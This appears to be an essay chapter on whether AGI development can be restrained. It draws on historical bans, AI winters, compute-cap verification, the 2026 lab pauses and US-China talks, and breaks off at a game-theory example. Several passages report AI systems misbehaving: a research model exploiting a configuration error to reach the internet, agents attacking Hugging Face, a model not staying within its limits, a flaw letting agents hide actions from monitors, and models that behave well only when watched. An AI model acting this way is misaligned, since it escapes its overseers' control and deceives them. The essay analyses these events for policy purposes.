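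Japan also fought no major war for more than two centuries after 1638, so its rulers had little reason to pay for better guns. They kept weapons under control and let them fall behind Europe's. This is some evidence that rulers can limit a military technology for a long time, but it is much weaker evidence than if Japan had given up guns altogether.

Even if three-quarters of Maas's candidates turned out to be like the electric car, forty would remain, enough to refute the claim that people never hold back a promising technology. These cases don't show how often people do so, because both collections began as searches for cases of restraint. Calculating a rate would also require a list of the tempting technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Bleek's count of nuclear programmes comes closest, but it covers only one technology.

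Erdil and Besiroglu, two of Mechanize's founders, raised a further objection in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They looked for technologies that could multiply economic output tenfold and found very few. None of the six cases offered gains on that scale. The closest comparisons they found were early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and England failed to stop those machines from spreading abroad. They conclude that regulation might delay AI's economic effects, but they see no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades.

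Heninger's answer, in effect, is that England was attempting something harder than preventing an invention, since copiers already have a working design and know that it is profitable. In the AI Impacts essay, he argues that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and that if regulators suppress it there, it usually doesn't move elsewhere. His example is nuclear power, where countries building new reactors still use types developed before 1970. But the same industry shows the limits of his argument, since China and India are building many reactors of those older types.

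### How long restraint has lasted

Heninger says that most of the evidence is for global pauses of about fifty years. He thinks it is useful for judging a hundred-year pause, but much less so for a thousand-year one. Matthew Barnett, another of Mechanize's founders, had argued that existing institutions might manage a fifty-year pause in AI through steadily tightening regulation, but that a thousand-year pause would need something more dramatic. Heninger, a defender of restraint, and Barnett, one of its best-known critics, therefore have similar views on whether a fifty-year pause is possible.

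A fifty-year pause is compatible with the strong inevitability claim, but the record of restraint is short partly because the technologies are recent. Nobody could have cloned a person or edited an embryo in 1900, so no ban on either could have lasted a century by now.

Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. Heninger doubts that a police state would last any longer than ordinary regulation. Each generation has to persuade the next that the institution is worth keeping, and if that fails, the institution will not survive, however much power it started with. The Biological Weapons Convention, which turned fifty in 2025, has already reached this point, since hardly any of the officials who negotiated it are still in office.

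## Whether AI resembles the technologies that were held back

Past cases of restraint help predict what will happen to AI only if AI shares the features that made restraint possible. The table lists the main candidates for those features.

| Feature that helps restraint | Where it was present | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes | Nuclear power | Weak: people can do the same work, but slowly and expensively |
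| Benefits that arrive slowly | Human cloning | Absent |
| Nothing to sell along the way | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Absent |
| One owner who can cancel it | America's biological weapons, South Africa's bombs | Absent |
| Public aversion | Nuclear power in Italy, human cloning | Mixed |
| Scarce materials that inspectors can find | Nuclear weapons | Present, but probably not for long |
| Danger to whoever builds it | Mirror bacteria | Present, if AGI might escape control |

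### Mechanize's two tests

Barnett and colleagues use the first two features to explain the best-known cases of restraint. They think a technology is easy to constrain when something else works about as well for nearly the same price. A country without reactors, for example, can burn coal or gas, or build dams. They grant that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but argue that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage. Cloning a person has been feasible for only about one human generation, so we can infer little from its absence about how people respond to a large and immediate temptation.

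AI passes neither test. No other technology promises to raise productivity in nearly every kind of work, and its owners can profit within months.

The tests also fit some cases that Barnett and colleagues don't discuss. The United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, and ordinary vaccine trials were a slower substitute for challenge trials. But the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too and built biological ones anyway, so a good substitute doesn't guarantee restraint. Solar geoengineering fits the tests poorly. It would work quickly and has no cheap substitute, yet nobody has used it on a large scale, probably in part because no single country would receive much of the benefit.

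Geoengineering suggests that Barnett and colleagues' tests for whether a technology can be restrained should also include whether its builder can keep the gains. AI looks hard to restrain by this test too, because a company can charge for its model and an army can keep one secret. Adding the test therefore doesn't undermine their pessimism about restraining AI.

However, today's models, and narrower systems that design drugs or predict the weather, could partly substitute for AGI. The better they get, the less people would give up by banning AGI. This would weaken the commercial motive to build AGI more than the military one, since a general who expects an enemy to have superintelligence won't accept a less capable system as a substitute.

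### What Maas thinks is missing

Matthijs Maas, who compiled the larger collection of cases, is cautious about AI for other reasons. He identified three features that seem to have helped governments and companies hold back on their own: the technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell in the meantime; a single institution owned it; or the public disliked it. He thought these features were absent or weaker in AI's case.

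The first weighs more heavily against restraint now than when Maas wrote in 2022. The nuclear-powered aircraft programme never produced anything an airline could buy, so no customers lost out when President Kennedy cancelled it. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model on the way to AGI and use the money to train the next. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, the largest stock-market debut on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

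President Nixon could end America's biological weapons programme by announcing that it was over, because the government owned it. Nobody can end AI development that way, because several companies in both the United States and China are working on it. But there are few enough of them that the two governments, acting together, could regulate nearly all the leading ones.

Public aversion is harder to judge. About 134,000 people have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but hundreds of millions use chatbots. When Italy closed its reactors, households still had electricity and noticed no difference. People would notice if a ban took away a tool they used every day, so campaigners have good reason to target only future systems.

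Maas's three features help explain why one government or company might stop by itself. For several rivals to stop together, each must be able to see that the others have stopped, and AI compares better with the historical cases on this point.

### What makes AI easier to control

Cutting-edge AI needs hardware that very few companies can make. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Embryo editing needs no equipment this scarce, which is partly why He Jiankui could do it with a small team. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them during construction.

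The US government already uses chips as a means of control. On 16 November it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule shows that a government can influence where the chips go, but also that the controls can be circumvented, since Washington was closing a gap in earlier ones. Each new restriction also gives China another reason to make its own chips, which American licences would not cover.

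AI developers are also exposed to the danger. The smoke from a coal plant mostly harms other people, but a laboratory that lost control of an AGI could be among its victims. In this respect AI is like mirror life, where some of the scientists best placed to build a mirror bacterium asked everyone not to build one. But the danger won't deter developers who think their own system is safe.

Even so, an AI system that disobeys is a bad product long before it is a threat to humanity. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests. OpenAI made that decision without a treaty. But a developer would get no such warning from a model that behaved well whenever it might get caught, and a model whose release is shelved has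 still been trained.

### Checking a limit on training

If governments agreed that nobody may use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, inspectors would have to find out where the chips are and what their owners have done with them.

Finding the chips is mostly bookkeeping. Chipmakers would register every advanced chip and its buyer, owners would report any sale, and inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for the second task. Each chip would occasionally save a kind of fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the record produces those fingerprints, which a false record probably would not.

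Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret training run used 1% of a country's registered chips, and inspectors examined 300 at random, the chance of missing all the chips involved would be about 5% (0.99 to the power 300). This calculation covers only registered chips, so a secret factory or a smuggled shipment would be a much bigger worry than cheating at a registered data centre.

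A training run of that size would be hard to hide today. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips and roughly 40 megawatts of electricity. Someone cheating could use only 2,900 chips, but the run would take almost three years.

A cap on training delays development, but it becomes steadily harder for inspectors to enforce as better methods reduce the computation needed. If that amount fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, the rate Aguirre cited for image recognition, a developer could match the original model in 100 days with about 300 chips after five years, and with three after ten. Nobody knows whether the trend would last that long, and a cap would itself slow progress, because researchers test new methods on large clusters. But if governments didn't want to keep lowering the cap, they would have to restrict research into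 better training methods, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now favour limits on what models can do over limits on computation. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes capability thresholds that developers may cross only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The company wants to set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. The result depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into pieces. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

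UA.News reports that Amodei's outline for legislation would also bar companies, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Enforcing that would require monitoring how a company's own staff use its models, which is one reason he wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies.

A capability limit doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper. But developers can measure a capability only after they have at least partly trained the model, and an inspector needs access to the model to check it. The United States and China are unlikely to give each other's inspectors access to their best models, so counting chips looks more practical for a treaty and capability limits for domestic regulation.

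### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies interrupted their own work several times in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack, and postponed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It tightened its security, blocked internet access and resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. In late October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses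 in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outsiders have much better evidence that OpenAI stopped than about whether it was safe to restart.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. In February, Anthropic had justified dropping its pledge to pause by arguing that if one developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, but it did not make this delay conditional on what its rivals did.

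It is hard to say how much this will slow Anthropic down. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued and should make up part of the lost time. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. By that measure, losing six weeks now sets Anthropic back about as much as losing twelve weeks would have then.

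The financial cost is unclear too. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. It had also put off going public in 2026 while it worked on safety, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but they also joined a major index and gained a favourable rating from a broker that day, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down suits the companies, because each more capable model costs far more than the last and investors want to see profits. If he is right, the pauses were less of a sacrifice than they appear, but they would also be easier to repeat.

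The gaps between competitors limit how long a pause can last. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to twelve months. If all the American companies paused for six weeks, they would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a one-year pause would use up all of it. One company can therefore stop for weeks without falling far behind, and the American companies could stop together for some months. A longer pause would give up the American lead unless China took part.

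Even a pause among American companies would need government help. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Regulators might also treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News.

### What governments have agreed to

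The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.

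Trump repeated the point at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump also said the technology was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

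In Shenzhen, Trump refused Xi's offer, although opponents of a slowdown often say that America can't stop because China won't. Xi gave up little by making the offer, since the country that is behind usually gains from a slowdown, and he didn't propose to halt anything. But Trump could have found out how serious Xi was by proposing terms. His refusal is good evidence that a joint slowdown is unlikely while he is president, but weaker evidence about the next few decades, because he has only about two years left in office.

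The two governments have agreed on some smaller steps. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The governments had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

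The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting in Shenzhen produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Washington's new chip rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

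These steps concern warnings, testing and the use of AI in war, and none would shrink or delay a training run. Companies have shown they can stop for weeks, but no group of rivals or pair of governments has yet tried to stop together for years. Such an attempt would eventually fail under the strong inevitability claim, but could succeed under the conditional claim. Because nobody has tried, we can't tell from the events of 2026 which claim is right.

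A warning channel can lead to more ambitious agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and agreed to ban most nuclear tests that summer. They didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after adding thousands of warheads. Inspectors could still count missiles then, because a missile silo was no easier to hide than it had been in 1963. AI negotiators may not have nine years, because AI development could become easier to hide. If the computation needed for a given model kept falling by a factor of 2.5 a year, a job that now takes 29,000 chips would take about eight after nine years.

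## What funding collapses and abandoned AI programmes show

No group of rivals has yet jointly halted AI research for years, but the field has nearly stopped several times because its funders lost patience. Researchers call these periods AI winters. They seem to be evidence against inevitability, because they show that AI can stall for a decade, but the field recovered every time.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

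In 1958 the US Office of Naval Research announced the perceptron, a simple neural network invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. A simulation on a $2 million IBM computer had correctly judged whether a square was on the left or the right 97 times out of 100. The *New York Times* reported that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that instant speech translation was one difficult step beyond that. Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the machine couldn't have told a square from a triangle of about the same size.

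In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, which proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections can't practically solve some problems that look easy, such as telling whether a shape is in one piece. People usually blame the book for ending neural network research. Papert (1988) retold this account as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one modelled on the brain and one artificial, in which the artificial sister wants all of Lord DARPA's research money.

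Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that most of the funding for neural networks had gone before Minsky and Papert's book appeared. A rival neural network group at Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding in 1966. Rosenblatt depended on the navy, whose grants were typically $40,000 to $50,000, and never won over the defence agency ARPA (later DARPA), which could give millions. Then Congress required military research to have a direct military use, and a colleague recalled that Rosenblatt's money "melted like summer snow". The book was the last of these setbacks. Minsky and Papert admitted that they had partly wanted to stop neural network research from taking money they thought others could use better.

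The proofs in Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) didn't cover networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that work on these networks would be sterile, and they were wrong. Paul Werbos described a practical way to train such networks in 1974, but few people noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the method in 1986. Developers still rely on it to train language models.

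### The Lighthill report

By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was worried that AI wasn't delivering the promised results, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). It asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to review the subject. He spent 39 days on the review and charged £491.40. The council published his survey, with other scientists' comments, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

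Lighthill wrote that no part of AI had had the impact its researchers once promised. Governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation and got very little useful from it. He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows too fast for any computer to search. In chess, for example, 30 legal moves at each turn give 27,000 possible sequences after three turns and about 590 trillion after ten. Programs worked around this only when people gave them detailed knowledge of one narrow subject, which made general intelligence look harder to achieve. Yet in 1972 respected scientists were still writing to him that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

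The Lighthill report led British funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. By 1979 Edinburgh's AI department, once among the best in the world, had only four academic staff, according to Williams (2024). Bundy (2019), in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, remembers drastic cuts "across the World", though American funders had their own reasons for cutting back.

In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) argues that Lighthill's criticisms of AI came from a lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems, not from fear that AI would work. Agar also shows that the research council gave Lighthill early guidance on his supposedly independent report.

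Some of Lighthill's judgements proved wrong. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, but in 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs built a neural network that read handwritten postcodes, and banks were soon using its successors to read cheques. He was more accurate about timing, expecting real benefits to be at least 25 years away, according to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018).

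### Three disappointments of the 1980s

British AI researchers regained their funding under a new name, "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which they chose to avoid association with Lighthill's report. Japan's Fifth Generation project also helped them. The Japanese trade ministry launched this ten-year, $850 million plan in October 1981 to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The British and American governments quickly started their own programmes.

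The Japanese researchers chose logic programming, in which people give a computer facts and rules and it draws the conclusions. They built machines with many processors to do this quickly, and the machines worked. But by 1992, when the main project ended, ordinary computers had improved so much that hardly anyone wanted a specialised one. The ministry had spent about $400 million by then, and it gave the software away.

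DARPA's Strategic Computing programme was a ten-year, billion-dollar initiative, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology. DARPA promised the air force an electronic assistant for pilots, the navy software for managing battles, and the army robotic vehicles. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, saw it as "a source of patronage for his professional family", according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). In 1987 another official, Jacob Schwartz, took over DARPA's computing office and made deep cuts to AI. He thought the agency should back technologies that were already on their way, and that AI wasn't one of them. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the programme's goals may have been premature.

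Matthijs Maas includes DARPA's Strategic Computing programme in his list of technologies that people held back. It would be a poor example of restraint, because DARPA would have paid for a robotic vehicle that worked. It offered a prize for one in 2004, and when no vehicle finished the course, it held another race in 2005, which five vehicles finished.

Customers, not officials, ended the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the favourite programming language of American AI researchers. Companies bought them for expert systems, programs that give advice on a narrow subject using rules collected from human specialists. By 1987, workstations from companies such as Bill Joy's Sun Microsystems could run Lisp nearly as well for much less money, and an industry worth perhaps half a billion dollars collapsed. Many expert systems had also proved costly to update and unable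 to handle cases their rules didn't cover.

### What came back

These events are hard to reconcile with the idea that progress in AI is automatic. American researchers mostly abandoned neural networks for more than a decade, even though they had a method and a promising way to extend it. Progress also depended on very few funders. One DARPA official could create a programme and another could cut most of it, and in Britain a single report was enough to bring about severe cuts.

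A defender of the strong inevitability claim can reply that the setbacks only delayed AI's development, which later resumed. The record supports this only in part, because researchers returned to AI's earlier goals but not to its earlier machines.

| What lost support | When | What returned |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks in the United States | Mid-1960s | Neural networks, from 1986 |
| AI research in Britain | 1973 | The same field under another name, from about 1983 |
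| DARPA's robotic vehicles | Late 1980s | Driverless cars, from 2005 |
| Lisp machines | 1987 | Special chips for AI, of a completely different design |
| Japan's logic machines | 1992 | Nothing similar so far |

According to Fisher and Severini, Vernor Vinge claimed in 1983 that people could be more certain that superhuman intelligence was coming than of the technical process that would produce it. That certainty was odd, but he was right to be less sure about the process. Governments were then funding work on Lisp and logic, and the approach that eventually succeeded was the one they had abandoned.

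How long the winters delayed AI depends on whether money or hardware was holding it back. Marshall Yovits, the navy official who had funded Rosenblatt, told Olazaran that a larger perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the 1960s. In 1987 the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski estimated that simulating the brain in real time would take at least 10^15 operations a second, and that this much computing power would cost $3 million by about 2015. If neural networks needed roughly that much computing power, twenty more years of grants would have achieved fairly little. On the other hand, Werbos's method went almost unused for twelve years, and chipmakers might have designed hardware for neural networks sooner if anyone had been buying it. The winters probably delayed modern AI by years rather than decades, but there is no way to test this.

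We also know about these recoveries because we are looking back from a boom. An observer would have seen a failed field in 1975 and might have seen one that had failed twice in 1992. The collapses would count as mere delays if AGI were eventually built, but it doesn't yet exist.

### Disappointment and caution

Nobody in these episodes was trying to prevent AGI. The funders would have paid for AI if it had worked, so the winters aren't evidence of whether people can give up a technology that does work. Good results are enough to end a halt caused by disappointment, but people who stop out of caution have to keep holding back after good results have made the technology both more tempting and more frightening.

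Every AI winter ended when governments and investors wanted to fund research again and no law prevented them, so the recoveries do not show that a treaty against AGI must fail. Lighthill's report is not a precedent for a ban either, because Britain gave up very little by cutting research that seemed unpromising.

The AI winters show that when funding is cut, researchers move to other subjects, students choose other fields, and most of the work stops rather than continuing in secret or in garages. Bernard Widrow, one of Rosenblatt's main rivals, moved to antennas and telephone systems, and the Stanford group went into robotics. A ban on large training runs would probably have the same effect, since these runs cost far more than a perceptron.

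But neural network research also survived outside the United States. During the 1970s, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and several groups in Britain continued it, often as part of psychology or neuroscience. When American researchers became interested again, they had plenty of foreign work to build on. A country that stops AI research alone should expect the work to continue abroad.

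### LeCun and Marcus on language models

The best current argument that AI will disappoint again is that language models lack something essential. LeCun, the most prominent person making this argument, left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. In September 2026 he repeated that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

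LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes. That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that text contains too little information for learning how the physical world works. But people born blind also grow up intelligent, so the quantity of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

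Another argument is that errors accumulate, because a language model writes one piece of text at a time and each piece depends on the ones before it. If every step carries a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.004%. The calculation holds only if the model can't notice a mistake and go back.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for over twenty years that neural networks generalise poorly to problems unlike those they trained on. He emphasised the findings of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Apple researchers tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The models managed a few discs but failed at ten, although one simple rule solves the puzzle for any number. Critics replied that ten discs take 1,023 moves, and that a model which can't list them all may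 still be able to write a short program that does.

Since then the evidence has mostly gone against the sceptics. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, tests something close to what Marcus says is missing. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids that follow an unfamiliar rule, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best score was 3% in May 2025 and 95% in OpenAI's own table of September 2026. Companies can train their models on similar puzzles, which makes the score less impressive than it looks, but a system that could only repeat what it had memorised would not get near 95%.

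Mathematics is a good test of the argument about accumulating errors, because one bad step can ruin a long proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many of them come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean version states the intended theorem. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean version could contain errors. In late November mathematicians were still checking the most famous result, a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

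The sceptics can still reasonably reply that developers can train a model intensively on mathematics and puzzles because a computer can mark the answers, but it can't mark the judgement of a diplomat or a nurse. In September 2026 Marcus disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and he had a good case by a definition that requires nearly all intellectual work. But he and LeCun have never claimed that AGI is impossible. Both want researchers to try other methods, and LeCun has founded a company to do so. If they are right, AGI needs another idea and will take longer, which is consistent with the strong inevitability claim.

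### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that AI may transform society as electricity did, but they don't expect a decisive moment when AGI arrives. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent that shapes its own future, and think people can and should stay in control of AI.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides technical change into stages that move at different speeds. Narayanan's slides of the same name use language models as an example. Inventing the model is one step, and turning it into a useful product, such as a code editor, is another. People then have to adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. Factory owners got little out of electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took about forty years. Safety rules slow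 adoption further in places such as hospitals and power stations.

On this view, a high test score measures only the first stage. Passing every medical exam doesn't show a model which hospital records are wrong or authorize it to sign a prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", as quoted by Stephens in a post with the same title as their essay, and prefer to ask how much power a system has, which depends on what people allow it to do. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi similarly complain that speculative writers treat AGI as a magic solvent for human institutions.

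According to a course page at Aalborg University, Denmark can rely more on adapting its existing rules if AI is normal, but might need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for hospitals and factories but weakest where the developer is also the user. An AI company that uses its models to do AI research doesn't have to wait for customers or regulators, and its staff are keen to reorganise their own work. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents didn't depend on anyone adopting them either. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research has bottlenecks too, such as the time experiments take, but these may last months rather than decades.

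They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and this has already been partly tested. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The result casts some doubt on the prediction but doesn't refute it, because giving to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests and the paper is a preprint. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

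Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, they haven't shown that AGI is avoidable. Someone could build it, and the economy could then take thirty years to absorb it. Its inevitability would matter less in that case, because people would still have time to decide what to do with it. Their case for slow change also relies on most societies adopting new technologies slowly, whether or not they want to.

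### What a new winter would take

Lighthill needed to convince only one research council, but another AI winter would require investors in several countries to lose confidence at about the same time and paying customers to stop renewing. The most likely cause would be a few expensive generations of models that each barely improved on the one before. There was little sign of that by late 2026.

A financial crash could come without any technical failure. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, many internet companies went bankrupt, but people kept using the internet and soon bought far more online. AI companies could similarly go bankrupt while their models and data centres passed to new owners. If the four biggest American spenders cut their planned 2026 spending of $725 billion by 90%, they would still spend more than 200 times as much a year as Strategic Computing did, after inflation. Much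 of this spending pays for running existing models, but even after such a cut, AI would have more money than in any earlier boom.

Forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the institute asked about a system better than a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

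The same experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The other 20% covers technical failure, war, deliberate prevention and disagreement over whether a machine qualifies, and the published figure doesn't break it down.

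## Whether belief in inevitability brings AGI about

The people who could build AGI also read forecasts about it. A chief executive who expects a rival to have AGI by 2032 may spend more to build it first, and AGI may then arrive sooner. Some critics conclude that predicting AGI helps bring it about.

In 1948 Robert Merton called this pattern a self-fulfilling prophecy, and his best-known example was a bank run. Jedlička complains that writers on AI risk usually leave out such effects. But Merton's term only covers predictions that are false at first. If AGI would have come at the same time anyway, the people who predicted it were right, but their prediction didn't bring it about. Anyone who says that belief is bringing AGI about therefore has to argue that people with other beliefs would build it later, or not at all.

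### Moore's law as a timetable

The sociology of expectations studies how promises about future technology affect what people do now. In Barkett's summary of work by Mads Borup and colleagues, promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise easier to keep. Such promises also support larger visions, called sociotechnical imaginaries. Harro van Lente, whose 1993 thesis helped start the field, described how promises turn into obligations. Once funders accept that something can be done, a laboratory that doesn't attempt it looks negligent.

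The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and guessed that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. Nothing in physics required chipmakers to keep to his schedule.

By the 1990s chip companies were using Moore's law as a timetable. American companies published a shared roadmap, later an international one, which set out how small transistors should be in each coming year and what problems engineers had to solve first. No company could produce a new generation of chips alone, because a factory needs lithography machines, chemicals and design software that suit the same size of transistor. A supplier would lose its customers if it prepared for slower progress than the roadmap forecast, and would have nobody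 to sell to if it prepared for faster progress. So companies aimed for the forecast date largely because they expected everyone else to. Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without Moore's forecast. Companies were competing to shrink transistors before he published it, and they might have kept up a similar pace. The case is good evidence that a forecast can coordinate an industry, but weaker evidence that it can create progress that wouldn't otherwise happen.

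### From forecast to race

The process that critics propose for AGI goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody with authority predicts AGI within a few years.
2. Investors put in money so as not to miss it, and researchers change jobs.
3. Rivals see the money and speed up.
4. Governments see foreign rivals and help their own companies.
5. That help, and the better models that the money has paid for, make the prediction look sound and attract more investment.

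Most of these steps have examples. Belsunces Gonçalves describes how hype makes investors think they have little time to act, so they commit before they can check the claims. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and that each briefly claimed top scores. In *Keep the Future Human*, a revised version of his 2023 paper, Aguirre notes that the US government was restricting chip exports while being advised to pursue an "AGI Manhattan project".

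One announcement can contribute to several steps. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute then cited his plan as a reason for the United States not to stop unilaterally, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*.

It is much harder to show that each step causes the next. The four laboratories might have released their models in the same weeks even if none of them had been thinking about AGI, because they compete for customers who want useful software. Belief probably mattered most at the beginning. OpenAI's first donors had no product to judge and had to rely on a prediction, whereas today's investors in AI companies can look at sales. But some of those sales may also depend on belief. The philosopher Eisikovits (2024)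 points out in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* that AI's advocates tell businesses they will fall behind without it.

### A game with two developers

A simple game shows when it matters what a developer believes about a rival. Two developers each decide whether to stop or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoff.

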